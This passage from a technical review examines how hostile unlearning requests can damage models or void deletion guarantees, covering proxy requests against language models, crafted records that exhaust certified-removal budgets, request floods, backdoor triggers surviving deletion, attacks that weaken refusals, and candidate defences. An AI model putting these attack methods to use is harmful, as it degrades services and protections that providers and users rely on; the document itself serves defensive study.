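$$g_V - \max\!\left(0, \frac{g_V \cdot g_F}{\|g_F\|^2}\right) g_F.$$

If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing the part of $g_V$ that lies along the other gradient leaves only 0.436 of the length of $g_V$. The more the two entities share, the less the provider can do for one without affecting the other.

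The table shows LLaMA's scores with gradient ascent.

| Domain | Entities | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Targets | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 |
| General facts | Requested | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| Medical terms | Targets | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.810 |
| Medical terms | Requested | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.655 |
| Social groups | Targets | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.781 |
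| Social groups | Requested | 0.787 | 0.382 | 0.460 |

On general facts, the repair restored 88% of what the targets had lost, but it also undid 47% of the requested forgetting. Under NPO the figures were 71% and 54%. The trade-off was much better for social groups, where the repair under gradient ascent again restored 88% but undid only 19% of the requested forgetting. On Qwen the repair undid little of the forgetting, but Qwen had not forgotten much to begin with, as the entities it was asked to forget still scored between 0.62 and 0.72 after unlearning.

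Partial reversal does no harm if the requester was an attacker, but the provider can't assume that. Suppose someone asks a provider to remove their personal data, and their name overlaps with a protected medical term. Because of that overlap, the repair would restore some of the data. If the provider had already confirmed the deletion, that confirmation would no longer be accurate. The provider would at least need to test the requested entities again after the repair, and in some cases would have to choose between an incomplete erasure and a damaged model.

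The provider could also wait until after unlearning, ask the model about the protected entities, and repair those whose answers got worse. In the experiments under NPO, this simpler method returned the general-fact targets to 0.797, compared with 0.740 for the two-step repair. But it also raised the requested entities to 0.745, compared with 0.585, so it undid most of the forgetting.

These tests favoured the two-step defence because the provider measured overlap the same way the attacker had when choosing the request, and every target was on the provider's protected list. The marked entities were therefore certain to include every target. The tests don't show what happens if the attacker uses a different measure or picks a target that isn't on the list.

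The high scores after repair may also overstate how much knowledge returned. For social groups on LLaMA with gradient ascent, the repaired model gave each token of the original reference answers an average probability of about 96%. Such a high probability suggests that it had partly memorized those answers, although it also answered a few differently worded questions correctly.

### Damage without an attacker

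Honest requests can also damage knowledge outside their scope. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tested the same LLaMA and Qwen models with 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. When LLaMA unlearned by gradient ascent, its perplexity grew 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about different topics. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points for the same three groups. NPO caused much smaller changes, including on the passages it was supposed to remove.

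Su and colleagues also express the damage relative to the forgetting achieved, which the comparison of proxy and random requests did not do. They divide the logarithm of the growth in perplexity elsewhere by the logarithm of its growth on the forget set. For the averages above, this gives

$$\frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 5.2} \approx 0.5$$

for different topics, so unrelated text suffered about half as much as the text that the model was meant to forget. The damage decreased with distance in meaning, which was also the best single predictor of it. This doesn't contradict the proxy results, because a pattern that holds on average leaves room for exceptions, and a proxy attacker searches for exceptions.

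An honest requester can also ask for the wrong things, because they can't see what the model has learned about them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this forget-set misalignment. They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. They trained LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the first two groups and everything about the other 180 authors, but not on the third group. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn either the first group alone, which left out facts the model knew, or the first and third groups, which added facts it had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps. Before unlearning, it was more than 0.99.

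| Request | Requested facts the model knew | Omitted facts about the same authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Known facts and unseen facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding the unseen facts hardly improved the forgetting but did much more damage to knowledge of other authors. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient from unseen facts overlaps with the gradient from the retained data far more than the gradient from known facts does. The extra damage looks smaller by another measure. The model still reproduced 64% of the correct wording for other authors after the first request and 61% after the second. It became less certain but gave much the same answers.

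They propose asking the model what it knows about the person, then building the forget set from the answers it gives consistently. In a test on the same benchmark, the researchers had not taught the model 54% of the facts in these forget sets, compared with 91% for sets built from a simpler request to recall facts. The estimated damage to retained knowledge was also much lower. But gradient ascent can damage other knowledge even with a well-matched forget set. When Kim and colleagues used the exact questions from which the model had learned about the 20 authors, the average probability of correct answers about other authors still fell from 0.989 to 0.331.

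The result of the request that left out known facts is hard to reconcile with the proxy attack. Facts about the same author share a name and presumably much of its representation, so unlearning some of them should especially damage the rest. Yet the omitted facts scored only slightly lower than facts about other people, 0.624 compared with 0.658. The formula for two gradients may explain this, since an author's birthplace and their father's profession require different outputs, which makes $\delta \cdot \delta'$ small however much the representations overlap. The proxy experiments, in contrast, unlearned and tested the same three kinds of question for every entity. Similar questions may therefore have contributed to the damage along with similar representations, although the unrelated entities were tested on those kinds of question too and showed less damage.

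## Can requests make unlearning too costly or void its guarantees?

Providers use unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining, and some methods are proven to produce a model close to a retrained one. An attacker can try to eliminate the savings or void the guarantee without making the model give wrong answers.

### An error budget for deletions

Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a proven limit on how far the result can differ from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, state the limit in terms of probabilities, because both training and removal involve chance. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $M$ the removal procedure. For every training set $D$, every record $z$ in it and every set $T$ of possible models, they require

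$$P\big[M(A(D), D, z) \in T\big] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big[A(D \setminus \{z\}) \in T\big] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, a property that 1% of retrained models have can appear in at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones.

Guo and colleagues propose an unlearning method for linear classifiers. During training, the provider adds a random term $b \cdot w$ to the loss, where $w$ is the weight vector and the entries of $b$ have standard deviation $\sigma$. To delete a record, the provider changes the weights by a single step $s = H^{-1} g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the record's share of the training loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights are close to those that retraining would produce,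 but the small difference could reveal something about the deleted record. The random term hides this difference as long as the difference stays small.

The provider therefore keeps a running upper bound $\beta$ on the error. It starts at zero, and each deletion adds

$$\gamma \, \|X\| \, \|s\| \, \|Xs\|,$$

where $X$ contains the remaining inputs and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss. The provider has to retrain from scratch, which resets $\beta$ to zero, as soon as

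$$\beta > \frac{\sigma \epsilon}{\sqrt{2 \log(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

The right-hand side is an error budget. With the values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above and $\sigma = 10$, it is about 2.3.

Removing an image from a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s took 0.04 seconds, while retraining took 15.6 seconds. The method is therefore fast if the budget lasts for many deletions.

### Records that use up the budget

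The amount of budget a deletion uses grows with the square of the step $s$, so a deletion that moves the weights five times as far uses 25 times as much. If the budget is 1 and an ordinary deletion uses 0.01, the budget lasts for 100 deletions, and the next one triggers retraining. If each deletion uses 0.25, the budget lasts for only four.

Some records from honest users also take a lot of computation to unlearn. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped digits needed the largest steps and typical ones the smallest. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) shows that an attacker can create such records on purpose. The attacker slightly alters some images, keeps their labels, contributes them before training and later withdraws them one at a time. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the other users' data and the model, but not the random term.

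The table shows the results for logistic regression on three image datasets and one dataset of movement-sensor readings. The first two columns of figures give the average number of deletions the provider could process before it first had to retrain. The last two give the share of deletions in a run of 500 that triggered retraining.

| Dataset | Ordinary records | Poisoned records | Retraining share, ordinary | Retraining share, poisoned |
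|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s only | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% |
| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% |
| FashionMNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% |
| Movement sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% |

In the first test on 3s and 8s, the attacker altered 20 of about 12,000 training images. The model's accuracy barely changed, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the attack. Checking the withdrawn records against the training data wouldn't reveal it either, since they were in that data.

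The attack worked about as well without white-box access, when the attacker used similar data in place of the real training set and knew only the type of model. On the 3s and 8s, the provider could process 7.88 deletions before retraining, and on all digits it could process 19.0. The attack was weaker when the attacker could change each image only a tenth as much, which let the provider process 72 deletions on the 3s and 8s.

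The removal and training times that Guo and colleagues measured can be used to roughly estimate how much an attack slows deletion. When 0.66% of deletions trigger retraining, a deletion takes 0.14 seconds on average. When an attack raises that share to 7.69%, the average is 1.24 seconds, nearly nine times as long but still about a thirteenth of the time needed to retrain after every request. In one setting with less noise, however, the first poisoned deletion always triggered retraining, although ordinary deletions also triggered it there after only about six requests.

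A provider could make the attack pointless by deducting the same worst-case amount from the budget for every deletion. Guo and colleagues derive such a bound, but for the 3s and 8s it is more than 80 per deletion and the budget is 2.3, so every request would trigger retraining. More noise or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes the budget last longer but lowers accuracy. Marchant and colleagues also consider rejecting records with unusually large influence, but this would exclude some honest people's data.

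The attack applies only to providers that use this kind of method. Guo and colleagues' proof covers linear models, including a linear layer on top of a network trained on public data, but not a whole deep network. Methods that always run for a fixed number of steps can't be slowed down this way, but Marchant and colleagues warn that a hostile record might instead cause these methods to delete data incompletely or produce an unpredictable model.

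### Scattered requests and partitioned retraining

SISA has no error budget, but its savings depend on how many shards the requests touch. For a batch of $K$ requests spread at random over $S$ shards of a dataset with $N$ records, Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that the provider has to retrain on an average of

$$N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right] - K$$

records. With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data, 20 requests on about 64%, and 60 requests on about 95%. These percentages hardly depend on the size of the dataset, so 60 requests do almost as much damage to the savings on a billion records as on a million.

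An attacker who knew which shard held each of their records could reach all 20 shards with 20 requests. The provider assigns records at random, which spreads the attacker's records across the shards, so an attacker who doesn't know the assignment can still reach them all with a few dozen more requests.

Batching limits how much retraining an attacker can force. If the provider handled the 60 requests one at a time, it would retrain 60 shards, which is as much work as three full retrainings. Handled in a batch, the requests would require at most one full retraining. However, the provider can only wait as long as the law allows, and an attacker can send more requests for the next batch.

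Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that real deletion requests affect about one record in a million. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would attract about 1,000 honest requests. If they arrived in one batch, they would already affect all 20 shards in a 20-shard system, so an attacker could do little to increase the retraining. Flooding matters more for a provider whose honest requests are rare enough for SISA to save money. As one countermeasure, Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the data of people likely to request deletion into separate, small shards. This helps only if the provider can predict who will ask, and attackers have an incentive to look like people who won't.

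### Floods that wear down a language model

Providers of large language models can rarely afford even partial retraining, so many unlearning requests are more likely to damage their models than to raise their costs. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to carry out a series of unlearning requests on Llama-3-8B. A single unlearning run had little effect on the rest of the model's knowledge, but after only 25 requests in sequence, accuracy had fallen sharply on both the forget set and the retain set.

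They attribute the collapse partly to overlap between requests. Different forget texts share ordinary words, and each update lowers the probability of those words a little further, until the model can hardly use them. Unstable updates and the growing distance from the original weights also contribute.

Their threat model includes an attacker who sends a large volume of requests to make the model collapse, which they compare to a denial-of-service attack. However, they tested repeated unlearning with ordinary requests, in sequences of up to 300. GPT-4o wrote the texts to be unlearned, which contain invented personal information, imitation copyrighted works and harmful content. The tests show how models degrade after many requests, but an attacker who chose the texts to do damage might need fewer.

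The proposed method, FIT, skips passages that repeat earlier requests, uses gentler unlearning for texts the model depends on heavily, and changes only the layers most relevant to each request. On Llama-3-8B, it scored up to 0.09 higher on forgetting and 0.08 higher on retention than two earlier methods for repeated requests, on scales from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues also report that models treated with FIT still did well on general tests after hundreds of requests. Skipping repeated passages should help against someone who sends the same material repeatedly, but would do little against many requests on unrelated subjects.

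A provider whose model has collapsed can restore weights saved before the flood of malicious requests. But this also undoes every legitimate deletion made since the save, so the provider has to repeat them.

### Requesters who look at the model first

Many unlearning proofs assume that the sequence of requests is fixed in advance, but people may ask for deletion because of something the model revealed. Gupta, Jung and colleagues show in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that such requests can break SISA's guarantee, even though SISA is an exact method.

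Their example uses models that work like lookup tables. Each model outputs the right label for any record it trained on and abstains on all others. Suppose there are 300 different records, each present twice, and the provider distributes the 600 copies at random over three shards. For about 200 records, the two copies land in different shards, so two of the three models vote for the right label. For the other 100, both copies land in the same shard, so only one model votes for the right label, which isn't a majority.

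Now someone asks the provider to delete both copies of each of the 200 records that the system labels correctly. SISA removes them and leaves the other records in their current shards, so the system mislabels all 100 that remain. Full retraining would reassign the remaining copies to shards, and the system would label about 67 of the 100 records correctly. Anyone can tell the two outcomes apart, although the guarantee requires them to be indistinguishable.

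The proof fails because it assumes the requests are independent of the provider's random choices. In the example, the system's answers reveal which copies share a shard, and the requester uses that information. The requester can do this without seeing the individual models or submitting a false record.

Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST, with the model for each shard made public. A network is usually more confident about images it has trained on, so they could guess which shard each image was in. They deleted the images they guessed were in half of the shards, then compared the accuracy of those shards' models with the others. With full retraining, either group would be equally likely to be less accurate, but under SISA the targeted group was less accurate more often than chance would explain.

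Their remedy is to hide the random choices with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one part of the input. The protected input is normally people's data, but here it is the provider's random choices. The provider adds noise when it combines the models' votes, so the published answers reveal little about the shards. If each prediction has privacy cost $\epsilon'$ and the total may not exceed $\epsilon$, with a small failure probability $\delta$, the provider can publish

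$$\left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon^2}{8\,\epsilon'^2 \ln(1/\delta)} \right\rfloor$$

predictions before it must retrain everything. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\epsilon' = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about 2,260 predictions. An attacker's queries count towards this limit like anyone else's, so the remedy could let an attacker force retraining just by using the model.

Gupta and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorem requires defeated the attack, with a modest loss of accuracy. A stronger attack might still succeed at that noise level.

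They count the method by Guo and colleagues among those that already withstand such requesters, because the provider draws its random noise after the deletion. But in the published algorithm, the provider draws the noise during training and keeps it until the next full retraining. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) warns that methods which randomise a lasting internal state only once can be open to attack, so the claim that this method withstands such requesters needs a better argument.

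*Forget Unlearning* also proves that a method can meet an even stricter definition than the one Gupta and colleagues use and still expose a deleted record. Suppose a requester has all records from Lyon deleted if the model reveals that Alice is in the training data, and all records from Lille deleted if it doesn't. Alice then has her own record deleted. Anyone who knows the requester's rule and can tell that the new model was trained without the Lyon records can conclude that Alice was in the data. Retraining from scratch wouldn't prevent this, because which records remain still depends on whether Alice's was in the original data.

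*Forget Unlearning* proposes applying differential privacy to the records themselves, so that a requester can never learn from the model whether a particular person is in the data. Guo and colleagues point out that a model that never memorises individual records has little need to unlearn them, but that most models trained with this kind of privacy are considerably less accurate.

### Copies that survive the deletion

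Duplicate records can also defeat unlearning even when the provider carries out the request correctly. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph and the provider deletes one, a retrained model still learns from the other. *Data Duplication* (2025) tested this by putting a backdoor trigger in the data to be deleted and leaving duplicates in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked on 99.6% of the deleted data after retraining from scratch.

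In another test, the retrained model classified 72.2% of the deleted images correctly, but a good classifier would also classify many unseen images correctly. The backdoor result is more convincing because a model wouldn't learn an arbitrary trigger without training on examples of it.

A malicious contributor could submit the same data under several names and then request the deletion of one copy. The provider would meet the formal definition of unlearning, yet the requester could show that the model still responded to the deleted data.

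*Data Duplication* finds that when a provider removes duplicates along with the requested records and unlearns by changing the labels, the method fails to forget exact copies and severely damages the model when the copies are only nearly identical.

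## Can a provider tell a hostile request from an honest one?

A provider that screens unlearning requests can try to determine whether the requester is who they claim to be, whether the submitted record was in the training data, whether the requester has a right to this deletion, and how the deletion would affect the model. A reassuring answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. For example, someone can prove their identity, submit genuine photographs of themselves that they have every right to erase, and still have chosen the ones whose removal would most damage the model.

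None of these checks reveals the requester's intent. A proxy request may not be malicious at all, because an honest user can send exactly the same names as an attacker and cause the same damage by accident. The defence in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* therefore does not try to infer intent and looks only at which other subjects the request puts at risk.

Researchers mostly use "unlearning verification" to mean checking whether the provider really removed the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to do this. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which uses cryptographic proofs for the same purpose, also considers data owners who submit modified data or send requests meant to degrade the model. Proving that the provider ran the update correctly doesn't prevent these attacks, because the correct update is what causes the harm.

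### What the law lets a provider check

Article 12 of the GDPR lets a provider with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity ask for the additional information needed to confirm it. This condition makes it hard to routinely demand a passport from everyone. The UK's amended version of the regulation keeps the same rule in its chapter *Rights of the data subject*. An identity check makes it harder for one person to send requests under many names and may deter attackers who don't want to leave a trace, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to use their own name.

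The same article lets a provider charge a reasonable fee or refuse when a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. The provider has to demonstrate that the request meets this standard. Many near-identical requests from one person probably would meet it, but a single request covering ten photographs probably wouldn't, even if an automatic detector had flagged it. In the earlier hypothetical case of the refusal classifier, more than half of the rejected records were honest, so a flag alone would be poor evidence that a request is hostile.

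The right to erasure doesn't obviously require the provider to update the model's weights using whatever file the requester uploads. If the file differs from the training record, the provider can arguably comply by removing its own record instead, as long as it can identify that record.

### Comparing a submitted image with the original

The strictest check is to store an ordinary cryptographic hash of every training record and compare each submitted file against those hashes. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so no crafted image passes. But the check also rejects many copies submitted by honest users. JPEG compression discards some detail, so a photograph that a phone or website has saved again no longer matches the file the provider collected.

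Huang and colleagues therefore tested six comparisons that tolerate small differences. Four were image hashes designed to change little when the picture changes little. The simplest, average hashing, shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records whether each square is brighter than the average. The fifth comparison, LPIPS, compares features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. The sixth measures the distance between the pictures' pixels, which requires the provider to keep full copies of its training images. In each case, the provider rejects an image if its distance from the closest stored one exceeds a threshold.

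The test used 100 CIFAR images. To represent honest variation, Huang and colleagues re-saved the originals as JPEGs at several quality levels. They made the hostile images with two versions of their attack, one with no limit on the changes and one that capped the total size of the changes.

They measured each comparison by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows how many hostile images the provider catches, and how many honest ones it wrongly rejects, as the provider moves the threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hostile image is farther from its original than a randomly chosen honest copy is from its own. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In an invented example, three honest copies are at distances 2, 4 and 6 from their originals. Each version of the attack has three hostile images, which gives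 nine hostile–honest pairs per version.

| Hostile images | Distances | Pairs in which the hostile image is farther | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of any size | 3, 5, 9 | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Small changes only | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 6 accepts all three honest copies but catches only one of the six hostile images. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches four hostile images but rejects two honest copies.

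In the experiment, AUROC was above 0.7 in most cases when the attacker could make changes of any size. With small changes it often fell well below 0.5, so the hostile images tended to be closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest of the methods. Pixel distance also failed against small changes, although it uses full copies. Limiting the attacker to small changes made the attack only slightly less damaging.

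### Why a crafted copy can look more genuine

All six methods measure how much an image has changed, but the damage depends largely on the direction of the change. In the linear example, aimed changes lowered the retained record's score about ten times as much as random changes of the same size typically would, and because the sizes match, no distance threshold can separate the two.

JPEG compression resembles the random case. It changes values all over the picture without regard to the model's weights, so it can move the picture far from the original and do little harm. An attacker who chooses every change based on the weights can do harm with a smaller total change, which can stay below the usual compression error.

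With an AUROC far below 0.5, a provider could reverse the test and reject images that are suspiciously close to the original but not identical. However, this would also reject honest copies saved at high quality, and an attacker could respond by making slightly larger changes. Honest variation is probably also wider in practice than in this test, because people crop, resize or screenshot their pictures. Accepting these versions would require an even looser threshold.

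### Unlearning the provider's own copy

Huang and colleagues propose a stronger protocol in which the provider uses the submitted image only to find the closest training images in its own records, then unlearns those. The submitted pixels never enter the update, so altering them has no effect unless it leads the search to a different record. In the linear example, the provider would find the original record, whose shared features are all zero, and the retained record would keep its score of 1. An honest user who submits a compressed copy would also get the right photograph removed.

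To match requests against its training data, a provider has to keep and index the whole training set, which many providers don't do. It also has to decide how close a match must be, because even an image of random pixels has a closest neighbour, and unlearning that neighbour would delete a stranger's record. Even a close match doesn't show that the record belongs to the requester, since two people can own nearly identical pictures of the same landmark.

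Even if a provider can find every requested record and verify who owns it, an attacker can still choose which of their own records to withdraw. In the selection experiment described earlier, the worst of 3,000 random ten-image sets left a retain-set error of 30.9%, compared with the usual 3.8%. If honest users' requests resemble random draws, about one ten-image request in 3,000 would do this much damage by chance. An attacker who could calculate which records to pick might find a more damaging set than random search did.

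Inspecting the submitted records isn't enough to tell a hostile request from an honest one. Camouflage records, for example, are in the training data, so a provider that looks them up there will find them. The attack by Arazzi and colleagues uses only unaltered images at the unlearning stage. A provider can also screen its training data or retrain from scratch, so Arazzi and colleagues are probably too pessimistic when they doubt that any defence can fully prevent such attacks.

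### Accepting only a name

A provider can also refuse to accept any records. Li and colleagues propose MAGE, a names-only method for language models in which the provider builds the forget set from the model's own answers.

It first asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the names, works, dates and places from each answer. Each item $v$ gets the score

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of answers that mention } v}{\text{number of answers}}.$$

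If seven of the ten answers mention a novel, its score is 0.7. A prize that appears in only one answer scores 0.1, and MAGE drops it as likely noise because it falls below the minimum score, which is 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the benchmark. The provider then asks the model how each remaining item relates to the person, which brings up more items. It links the items that come up together, producing a map of what the model reliably recalls.

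To create training data, MAGE follows random paths through the map, favouring strong links and items it has visited less often. For each pair of linked items, the model writes a short factual statement, then a question whose answer is the person's name. The provider computes the forgetting loss only on the answer. MAGE also writes questions about related people and things, which the provider can use to protect nearby knowledge.

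Li and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on eight famous people from the RWKU benchmark. The first two columns of figures show how much of the correct answer the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows its score on a general trivia test.

| Unlearning method | Person to be forgotten | Related knowledge | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
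| Gradient ascent | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 |
| Gradient ascent, protecting related questions | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |
| NPO | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

NPO removed about half of what the model could reproduce about the person, but it also removed 41% of the related knowledge and cut the trivia score by 59%. Li and colleagues say that MAGE preserves overall usefulness. A multiple-choice knowledge test supports this, with a drop from 0.424 to 0.412 under NPO, but the trivia results don't. A forget set that other researchers built from Wikipedia with GPT-4o gave a similar trivia score under NPO, 0.153, so the names-only design probably didn't cause the loss.

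The generated statements don't need to be true. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements from 0% to 100% under gradient ascent, and the results hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that adding unseen facts to a forget set damages other knowledge. The difference may be that MAGE's errors are claims the model itself tends to make, whereas Kim and colleagues added true facts that the model had never learned. If so, MAGE would suit the dentist whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted fraudster, because the model's repeated false claim would end up in the forget set.

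MAGE can miss things that matter to an honest requester. For one of TOFU's invented authors, it recovered the birthplace, the genre and several books, but not the author's gender or the parents' occupations. A name is also too broad a target for someone who wants only the influence of one article removed and doesn't mind the model knowing who they are.

MAGE should block crafted records and the harmless-word attack, although Li and colleagues tested it only on honest requests. It doesn't stop proxy requests, which also need only names. To protect related knowledge, MAGE uses questions built from things the model mentions alongside the requested person. These questions may not protect the target of a proxy request, which need not have any obvious connection to the names in the request.

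MAGE took an average of 88 rounds, each with up to ten queries, to map what the model knew about a famous person, and about 14 rounds for one of TOFU's invented authors. Because sending a name takes only seconds, a provider that used MAGE would still have to limit how many names one person can submit.

### Repairing the model with spare records

Since a valid request can be harmful, a provider may have to protect the model as well as check the request. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) propose a method they call healing. The provider sets aside some of its data before training. When it unlearns a record, it picks a similar one from this spare data and briefly trains the model on it, together with the retained data.

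They tested this on three image classifiers, each made to forget 25 images from one class. On CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 66.8%. Influence unlearning, which uses second derivatives to estimate how a record affected the weights, lowered it to 80.3%. After three passes of healing, the best results were 91.4% and 91.2%, slightly above the 91.0% of a model retrained without the 25 images.

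Most of the recovery seems to come from the extra training, whichever spare records are used. The 91.2% came from a run that used only the retained data. In a harder test, the handwritten-digit model had to forget the 25 images with the worst output scores, and Jasiorski and colleagues compared similar spares with random ones. The table gives accuracy after five passes. A retrained model reached 98.7%.

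| Unlearning method | Before healing | Similar spares | Random spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher forgetting | 78.2% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Influence unlearning | 11.7% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

After influence unlearning, which did by far the most damage, the random spares ended up working better than the similar ones. They were worse after a single pass, at 65.7% compared with 74.7%, so similar records may speed up early recovery without improving the final result.

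Setting aside spare records leaves less data for training, which can lower accuracy. In these experiments, the spares made up 30% of the training data. The CIFAR-10 model trained on the remaining 70% was 91.5% accurate before any unlearning, while one trained on the full set in the same paper reached 95.3%. Some of that gap may come from differences in the test images, but it is larger than any benefit the similar spares showed on CIFAR-10.

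It is also unclear how far healing is compatible with real deletion. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that, paradoxically, a similar replacement brings back some properties of the removed record, and they describe the method as suited to meeting formal requirements without truly removing knowledge. This is not a problem when someone withdraws one cat photograph out of thousands. But if a person wants a model to forget them, the most similar spare record might be another article about them.

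The experiments didn't include crafted records, and they measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether healing would remove a backdoor or correct a single targeted error. Jasiorski and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that honest requests arriving at the same time might weaken an attack. However, Song and colleagues' attack on refusals still worked when the provider mixed in ten honest records for every hostile one.

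### Testing the updated model before release

A provider can keep the old model in service until the new one has passed a set of tests. No published work seems to have evaluated this as a defence against hostile requests, but the attack experiments suggest what it would catch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Huang and colleagues, white-box attacks lowered accuracy on fresh test images by 80 to 82 points on average. After honest requests for ten images, test accuracy averaged 86.9%, with a spread of 3.9 points. A rule that blocked any update that lowered test accuracy by more than ten points would have stopped the white-box attacks and rarely blocked an honest request.

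Attacks that change only a few answers would pass an accuracy test. In a test set of 10,000 images, one additional wrong label lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the normal variation between honest requests. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents malicious requests that change a model's confidence in its predicted labels without changing the labels. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever its classifier's confidence is below 90%. If an attack raised the confidence in a wrong answer from 60% to 95%, no doctor would see the scan, yet the accuracy test would give the same result.

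A provider can add tests of confidence, refusals and subjects it particularly wants to protect. To detect damage from proxy requests, it has to test subjects outside the request. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge*, standard verification covers only the requested entities, so the model passes while the damage lies elsewhere. The added tests could still miss the harmless-word attack, which scope-aware unlearning addresses during training.

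If an honest request fails the tests, the provider would still have to act on it by trying a gentler update, retraining, or blocking the information with an output filter.

### Limits on updates, limits on requests, and rollback

Another safeguard is to cap how far a single request can move the weights. In the linear example, the honest request changes the weights by a distance of 1, and the hostile one by

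$$\sqrt{1^2 + 100 \times 0.12^2} \approx 1.56.$$

If the provider scales every update down to a length of at most 1, the hostile request lowers each shared weight from 0.1 to 0.023 instead of $-0.02$. The retained record then scores 0.23, and the classifier still classifies it correctly. But a second identical request lowers the shared weights to $-0.054$ and the score to $-0.54$, so the attack still succeeds with two requests instead of one.

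*FedMUA* by Chen and colleagues tested this idea in federated learning, with a defence that scales down unusually large updates. The defence only partly stopped the attack. The paper describes it as treating any update above the upper quartile as malicious. Taken literally, this would shrink about a quarter of the updates in every round, even if all the clients were honest. There seems to be no published test of a similar cap on a single central model.

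A limit on the number of requests would help against floods and against attacks that depend on a sequence of deletions. It would also slow attackers who have to withdraw hundreds of images, as in several of the backdoor experiments, but it would do little against an attack that needs only ten. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, so it depends on the identity check. It would affect the honest users with the most data, such as a photo agency or someone deleting an account after ten years. The GDPR normally gives a provider one month to act on a request and allows up to two more months for complex or numerous requests, so the provider can delay large requests only for a limited time.

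If the provider rolls back to weights saved before the damage, it also undoes later honest deletions, so it needs a log of requests to repeat them. To find the harmful request among 1,000, it could repeat the first 500, test the model, and keep halving the range. This takes about ten tests if the damage is visible and comes from one request. The saved weights still contain data that people have asked the provider to erase, so it can't keep them forever. If it deletes them before noticing an attack, the damage is permanent unless it retrains the model. The attack papers don't test rollback, although restoring an exact copy of the old weights certainly undoes the update.

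The table covers attacks on the live model's weights and shows which safeguards researchers have tested. Two safeguards described earlier, repair after proxy requests and the detector for requests that weaken refusals, each address one type of attack.

| Check or safeguard | What it should stop or weaken | What gets past it | Honest requests it would block or harm | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
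| Identity check | Many requests from one person under different names | Any attack by someone using their own name | People who can't or won't prove who they are | No |
| Exact file match | Crafted records | Selected genuine records, camouflage records, proxy requests | Compressed or resized copies | No, but it works by construction |
| Image hashes and distances | Invented records and large changes | Small crafted changes, and everything that passes an exact match | Poor-quality copies, if the threshold is strict | Yes, and they mostly failed against small changes |
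| Unlearning the stored copy | Crafted changes of any size | Selected genuine records, camouflage records | Requests about data the provider no longer has | Partly, using selected genuine records |
| Names only (MAGE) | Crafted records, harmless-word attack | Proxy requests | Requests to remove one particular record | Only on honest requests |
| Healing with spare records | General loss of accuracy | Unknown for backdoors and single wrong answers | None blocked, but some removed content may return | Yes, on image classifiers without crafted records |
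| Tests before release | Large losses of accuracy, loss of refusals | Single wrong answers, hidden triggers, damage to untested subjects | Requests that do damage by accident, which the provider must handle another way | No |
| Cap on update size | Damage from a single large update | Damage spread over several requests | Requests from people or clients with unusual data | Only in federated learning, with partial success |
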